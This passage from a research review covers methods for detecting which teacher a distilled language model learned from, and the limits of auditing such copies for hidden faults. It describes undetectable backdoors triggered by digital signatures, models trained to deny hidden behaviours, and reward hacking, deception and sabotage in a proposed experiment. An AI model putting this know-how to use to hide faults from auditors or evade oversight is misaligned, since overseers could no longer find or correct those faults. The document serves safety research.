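Checking which candidate teacher's text a student model rates as most probable is a poor way to find its real teacher. A student should give a high probability to the text it was trained on, but some models write such predictable text that almost any other model rates it as highly probable too. When Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this method on twelve students of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, it picked the wrong teacher every time.

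One way to detect distillation is to measure how much the student model has changed from a reference, ideally a version of the student from before the suspected distillation.

1. Choose some public prompts, which need not be the ones used in the distillation.
2. Have every candidate teacher answer them.
3. For each answer y, compute the average surprise per token under the student, ℓ_S(y), and under the reference, ℓ_R(y). A token's surprise is minus the logarithm of its probability.
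4. Average the score ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y) over each candidate's answers. The candidate with the highest average is the likeliest teacher.

Suppose candidate X's text has an average surprise of 1.2 under the reference and 0.9 under the student, while candidate Y's has 0.6 and 0.5. X is the better guess because its text's surprise is 0.3 lower under the student than under the reference, while Y's is only 0.1 lower. The obvious method would pick Y because Y's text is more probable under the student.

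Rawat and colleagues trained small models on three teachers' solutions to mathematics problems and kept the 19 students whose mathematics improved. They identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students, and identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven published models. They combined the scores in two ways and reported whichever did better. In a test with one small student, the right teacher already ranked first after 32 training examples, for each of the three teachers.

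The method fails when the auditor can't see the right text. Using only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, Rawat and colleagues failed to identify it as the teacher of any of the seven published models. This is a serious limitation because many companies hide their models' reasoning. The method is also less reliable when the teacher is given unusual instructions during distillation. When the researchers had a Llama teacher write in a special format, they identified it for only two of four students, or three of four after showing the models samples of the student's own writing. The choice of reference model can matter just as much. When GPT-OSS-120B taught a Llama student that had already learned to follow instructions, using a base model as the reference led to the wrong answer.

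A real auditor also doesn't know whether the true teacher is among the candidates. Rawat and colleagues therefore named the top candidate only if it led the runner-up by a minimum margin. When they set that margin using other students of the same teachers, 83% of their decisions were correct. Accuracy fell to 60.5% when they set it without any students of the teacher in question, and guessing would have given 50%. They also wrongly named a teacher for five of the 19 students after removing the true teacher from the candidates.

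Rawat and colleagues then tried the method on models whose training histories are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 is a standard example of a reinforcement-learned teacher, but its scores were among the highest for text from OpenAI's o1 and from a preview of QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. If R1 learned from either, its training included imitation. The researchers call these results preliminary. Their reference for R1 was an older, far smaller DeepSeek model, and the candidates may have learned from one another. One of the researchers also works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

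### Traces in sentence structure

An auditor who can see only a model's text can instead look for traces of its teacher in the grammar. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on text from one of five larger models and tried to work out which. Similarity between the student's words and the teacher's was almost useless, but grammar worked better. They replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old dog slept" became "determiner, adjective, noun, verb", and looked for common sequences of four parts of speech. This identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

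*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOUT, a more accurate method based on the same idea. The auditor gives 200 prompts to the suspected student and to every candidate, keeps the first 2,000 characters of each answer, and counts every sequence of three to five parts of speech. A candidate's profile is the average of its counts over all the prompts. The auditor then drops the 15% of sequences whose frequency varies least between candidates, because they do little to distinguish the candidates.

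Next, the auditor measures the distance between each of the student's answers and each profile. The distance is zero when the sequences occur in the same proportions. Some candidates write so conventionally that every model is close to them, so SCOUT adjusts for how close the other candidates are:

Z = (student's average distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of the other candidates' distances

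Suppose the student's distance to candidate X is 0.30 and the other candidates' average distance to X is 0.40, with a spread of 0.05. Then Z is −2. For candidate Y the figures are 0.25, 0.26 and 0.05, so Z is −0.2. The student is closer to Y than to X, but so are the other candidates on average. X has the lowest Z, so it is the likely teacher. If the two lowest scores are too close together, the auditor does not name a teacher.

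The patterns can be mundane. Llama-3.3-70B often uses headings such as "Step 2", Qwen3-8B repeatedly writes "let me", and an older Llama model ended up writing "I hope it is correct" in 140 of 200 mathematics answers.

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve published models that other groups had made by further training two distilled copies of R1. Ten of the twelve had since been trained by reinforcement learning or self-play, without any more of R1's answers. SCOUT still identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, on two sets of mathematics prompts and two of ordinary conversation. The reference-based method did equally well on mathematics when given the original base model for comparison, but on conversation it identified R1 for at most four of the twelve. A model whose latest training was reinforcement learning can evidently still show traces of an earlier teacher.

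Jang and colleagues also tested two groups of 19 newly distilled students, one trained on mathematics and the other on conversation. SCOUT detected the teacher of 18 students in the mathematics group and 15 in the conversation group. When the researchers removed the right teacher from the list, SCOUT never matched a student to a wrong one. With only 19 cases per group, this result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 15% in each.

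SCOUT usually fails to identify a model's teacher when the candidates include other models distilled from the same teacher. Jang and colleagues tested it on seven models that had learned from R1. It identified R1 as the teacher of all seven, but of only one when the other six were added to each model's list of candidates. Further distillation can also hide the original teacher. After students had trained on about 120 answers from a new teacher, SCOUT attributed 33 of 36 to that teacher. In a similar set of 18, the researchers trained students on 1,000 answers from the new teacher and then removed it from the list. SCOUT identified the original teacher six times, no better than chance.

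### What a teacher's traces reveal about risk

Both methods start from a model suspected of being distilled and look for its teacher, so they don't show which of two models came first. Suppose an auditor has a base model and two unlabeled descendants, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other distilled from the first. Because the two write alike, each should give the other's text a higher probability than the base model does, and their sentence patterns should be similar whichever is treated as the student. The auditor could conclude that the models are related, but would need release dates or other evidence to tell which was distilled from the other. Both studies also used students trained on finished text, so their accuracy figures may not apply to on-policy distillation.

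The traces are mostly harmless. For example, Rawat and colleagues found that o1 and its successor o3 use unusual typographical characters more often than other models, and that students of o1 partly inherit this tendency. A student could inherit either its teacher's typography or a hidden fault without the other.

Identifying a teacher can still help with safety indirectly, because an auditor can look up the teacher's known faults and test the student for them, including faults like the French backdoor that leave no visible sign in the student's training data. Failing to find a teacher is much weaker evidence. Jang and colleagues warn that it doesn't show the model had none.

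### Reasoning models side by side

Comparing how teacher and student models behave should reveal more about risk than searching for verbal habits. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, January 2026) compares R1 with six models distilled from it. The first Chinese phrase comes from a story about a man who tries to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan and forgets his own.

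Hu and colleagues gave the models arithmetic, logic and everyday reasoning problems that people had also solved while being timed. If a model works as people do, it should write more reasoning on the problems that take people longer. For R1, the correlation between the length of its reasoning and human reaction times averaged 0.64. For the distilled students it was 0.34, lower than the 0.53 for ordinary instruction-following versions of the same small models. The researchers conclude that students copy the length of a teacher's reasoning without learning when it is worth thinking longer.

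However, the models also differed in size. R1 has 671 billion parameters, while its students have between 1.5 and 70 billion. DeepSeek-V3, a large model without R1's reasoning training, reached 0.56, so size could account for much of the gap. The instruction-following models also weren't the students' starting points. According to Jang and colleagues, for instance, DeepSeek built the two smallest Qwen students from base versions that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Separating the effect of training from that of size would require a small model that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and the comparison didn't include one.

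Hu and colleagues also report that the students used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the instruction-following models. They interpret this as padding at a constant rate, but they computed only one average per model, which can't show whether the extra tokens went to the hard problems.

People who monitor models rely on their written reasoning, so the result would matter for safety if a student's reasoning had less to do with how it reaches its answers. A correlation with reaction times doesn't measure that connection. A better test would be to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

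In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a distilled model answer new questions in mathematics and science, then computed how probable each sentence was under the teacher, the original student and the distilled model. If the teacher gives a sentence a probability of 0.6 per token and the original student gives it 0.2, the sentence probably reflects the teacher's influence. If both give it 0.3 and the distilled model gives it 0.7, distillation has strengthened something the student could already do. On average, these two kinds made up more than 70% of the sentences at each position in an answer.

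In the smaller distilled models, the strengthened sentences were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. So distillation can bring out a student's own faults as well as pass on the teacher's. A developer who catches a copy misbehaving could use this method on the transcript to decide which model to investigate next. However, the method only shows which model would have been likely to write a sentence, not what caused the copy to write it.

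### Signs inside the model

Access to the weights may help identify the copy. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a model's weights. Training on written examples changed most of them. An auditor who also has the base model could guess that the descendant with fewer changed weights is the reinforcement-learned one.

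That guess might be wrong for the closest copies. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to training on text that is close to what the model already writes. On-policy distillation also trains on such text, so it could leave about as many weights unchanged. The number of changed weights also doesn't show whether a model is safe. Ten percent of an 8-billion-parameter model is 800 million weights, far more than a backdoor needs.

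A model's internal activity can reveal what its training was about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave a base model and its fine-tuned version the same text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and subtracted one model's internal activity from the other's. When they added this difference back while the fine-tuned model was writing, it produced text resembling its training data. This method could expose a narrow fault trained into a model. The trace became weaker when they mixed ordinary text into the training data, so it may be hard to find in a copy distilled on a wide range of prompts.

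The second question, about risk, requires predicting what a model will do in new situations. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Internal features that they had shown to affect the answer predicted correctness on unfamiliar inputs better than features that only correlated with it. An auditor could in principle compare such mechanisms in a teacher and its copy. But Huang and colleagues worked on tasks where they could identify the mechanism and check the answer. Nobody has identified the mechanism of scheming in a model that learned it in ordinary training, if such models exist.

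*AuditBench* (2026) provides some evidence that how a model acquires a fault affects how easily auditors find it. The benchmark contains 56 models, each given one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret political loyalty, and trained not to admit to it. Automated auditors found the behavior more often in models that had learned it from documents describing it than in models that had learned it from demonstrations. More thorough training in denial also made the behavior harder to find. Distillation is more like learning from demonstrations, but the benchmark doesn't compare distilled copies with reinforcement-learned teachers.

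### What testing cannot find

If two models give identical outputs, no test of their outputs can show which is the copy. Jang and colleagues prove a more general limit. Suppose an auditor knows that one of two histories is the true one, with even odds, and sees a set of answers. The auditor's chance of choosing correctly is at most

(1 + TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two histories give to any set of possible observations. When TV is 0, the limit is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. If one answer has a TV of 0.001, then 200 independent answers have a TV of at most 0.2, and the auditor can be right at most 60% of the time.

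The limit depends on the prompts, so it says nothing about a rare trigger that none of the auditor's 200 questions includes.

Someone can even hide a trigger so well that searching for it is infeasible, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their construction uses a digital signature, the kind of code a bank uses to confirm that a message came from a particular customer. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature, but a program can check one without the key. The backdoored model checks each input for a hidden valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as the original model would.

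An auditor without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, and no efficient method can do that if the signature scheme is secure. The theorem covers auditors who can only query the model. An auditor who can read the weights might notice the signature check, although Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to hide a backdoor from such an auditor for certain simple kinds of model, under a further cryptographic assumption.

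Suppose a developer who doesn't have the key distills a teacher with this kind of backdoor into clean weights. None of the developer's prompts will contain a valid signature, so the copy learns only from answers that a teacher without the backdoor would also have given, and it never acquires the backdoor. The two models could pass all the same tests, but someone with the key could use the backdoor only in the teacher. The difference in training therefore makes the copy safer in this case.

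The theorem concerns backdoors that someone plants on purpose. It gives no reason to think that reinforcement learning or distillation produces them by accident, and no cryptography would protect an accidental fault. Cues that resembled the training data, such as fishing or Python code, were enough to trigger the conditional misalignment described earlier.

### An experiment that could separate the views

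None of the studies so far compares a reinforcement-learned model with close copies of it, repeats each kind of training, and then tests all the models in situations where they might behave differently. Such an experiment is feasible with a small model.

The experiment would use reinforcement learning on programming tasks to train 20 teachers from one base model. Ten would train on tasks with faulty checks that let cheating earn a reward, as in Jose and Stastny's experiment. The other ten would train on repaired tasks where cheating is impossible. Within each group, only the random seed would differ.

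The researchers would then distill every teacher into two fresh copies of the base model and two networks with random weights. Distillation would use only ordinary prompts and repaired tasks, so no copy would train on examples of its teacher cheating. This makes 80 copies, or 100 models counting the teachers. The copies that start from random weights would also have to learn language from their teachers. That takes far more text, which is the main reason to use a small model.

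Before testing, the researchers would measure each copy's average KL divergence from its teacher on a separate set of ordinary prompts. The copies with random starting weights would probably match their teachers less well, and the effects of a poor match could be mistaken for effects of training history. To avoid this, the researchers could also save the other copies partway through distillation, when their divergence is equally high, and compare them with the randomly initialized copies.

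All 100 models would then take two kinds of test, which the researchers would fix in advance:

- **Changed incentives.** The models get tasks with faulty checks, tasks where a prompt says that nobody is watching, and tasks where cheating now lowers the score. Other tests offer a way to gain from deceiving a user or sabotaging a colleague's work. Each prompt runs many times, because a student that predicts a mixture of agents should vary more from run to run than its teacher.
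- **Identical further training.** Every model trains on the same harmless examples in the same order, and separate copies of it train on a small number of harmful ones. The researchers repeat the first tests at regular intervals to see how fast each model changes.

Two copies of the same teacher, distilled into the same starting weights, differ only by chance. If the teacher differs from its copies no more than they differ from each other, the kind of training has made no visible difference. Even a real effect can be too small to help much in telling a teacher from its copy. Suppose teachers sabotage work 4 percentage points more often than their copies on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points across teachers. With 20 teachers, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the effect is very probably real. But if the differences follow a bell curve, the copy would sabotage work more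 often than its teacher in about a quarter of pairs.

No result could refute the proof that identical outputs carry identical risk. But people who rely on it in practice usually assume that a close match on ordinary prompts will hold elsewhere. They should predict that teachers and copies differ no more than repeat runs do, at least before further training. Goal reductionists such as Belrose and Pope could accept larger gaps if the gaps closely followed the training data. They would expect teachers that had practiced cheating to cheat more than copies that hadn't, mostly on tasks resembling the practice.

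If training instead gives models internal goals, models with different training histories should differ more than models from repeat runs of the same training, and a model's misbehavior should form a pattern. A teacher that wants high scores would exploit faulty checks, deceive a grader when that raises its score, and stop cheating once cheating lowers its score. A model with only a habit of cheating might keep cheating even then. If these behaviors all serve the same goal, safety training against one should also do less to prevent the others. Large differences between teachers with the same training would not count against this view, since Carlsmith thinks chance events early in training could determine a model's goals. But if a model's behavior in one test did not help predict its behavior in the others, that would be evidence against the view.

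Someone who treats training history as evidence would expect the details of the training record to matter. On this view, teachers trained on faulty tasks could well differ more from teachers trained on repaired ones than teachers differ from their copies. During the further training, this person would expect the copies with random starting weights to be slowest to relearn anything their teachers had suppressed, as in the unlearning experiments. To test the view directly, one group of forecasters would see only the models' scores on ordinary tests, and another would see both the scores and the training records. Before the results come in, both groups would predict how often each model cheats, deceives and sabotages. If the second group's forecasts are no more accurate than the first's, the records add little to an estimate of risk.

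The experiment could still miss the risks people fear most. Small models may be unable to form long-term plans or work out that they are in training, so finding no difference between small teachers and their copies would be weak evidence about models that can. The experiment would also need many more than 20 teachers to detect a fault that appears in one teacher out of a hundred.
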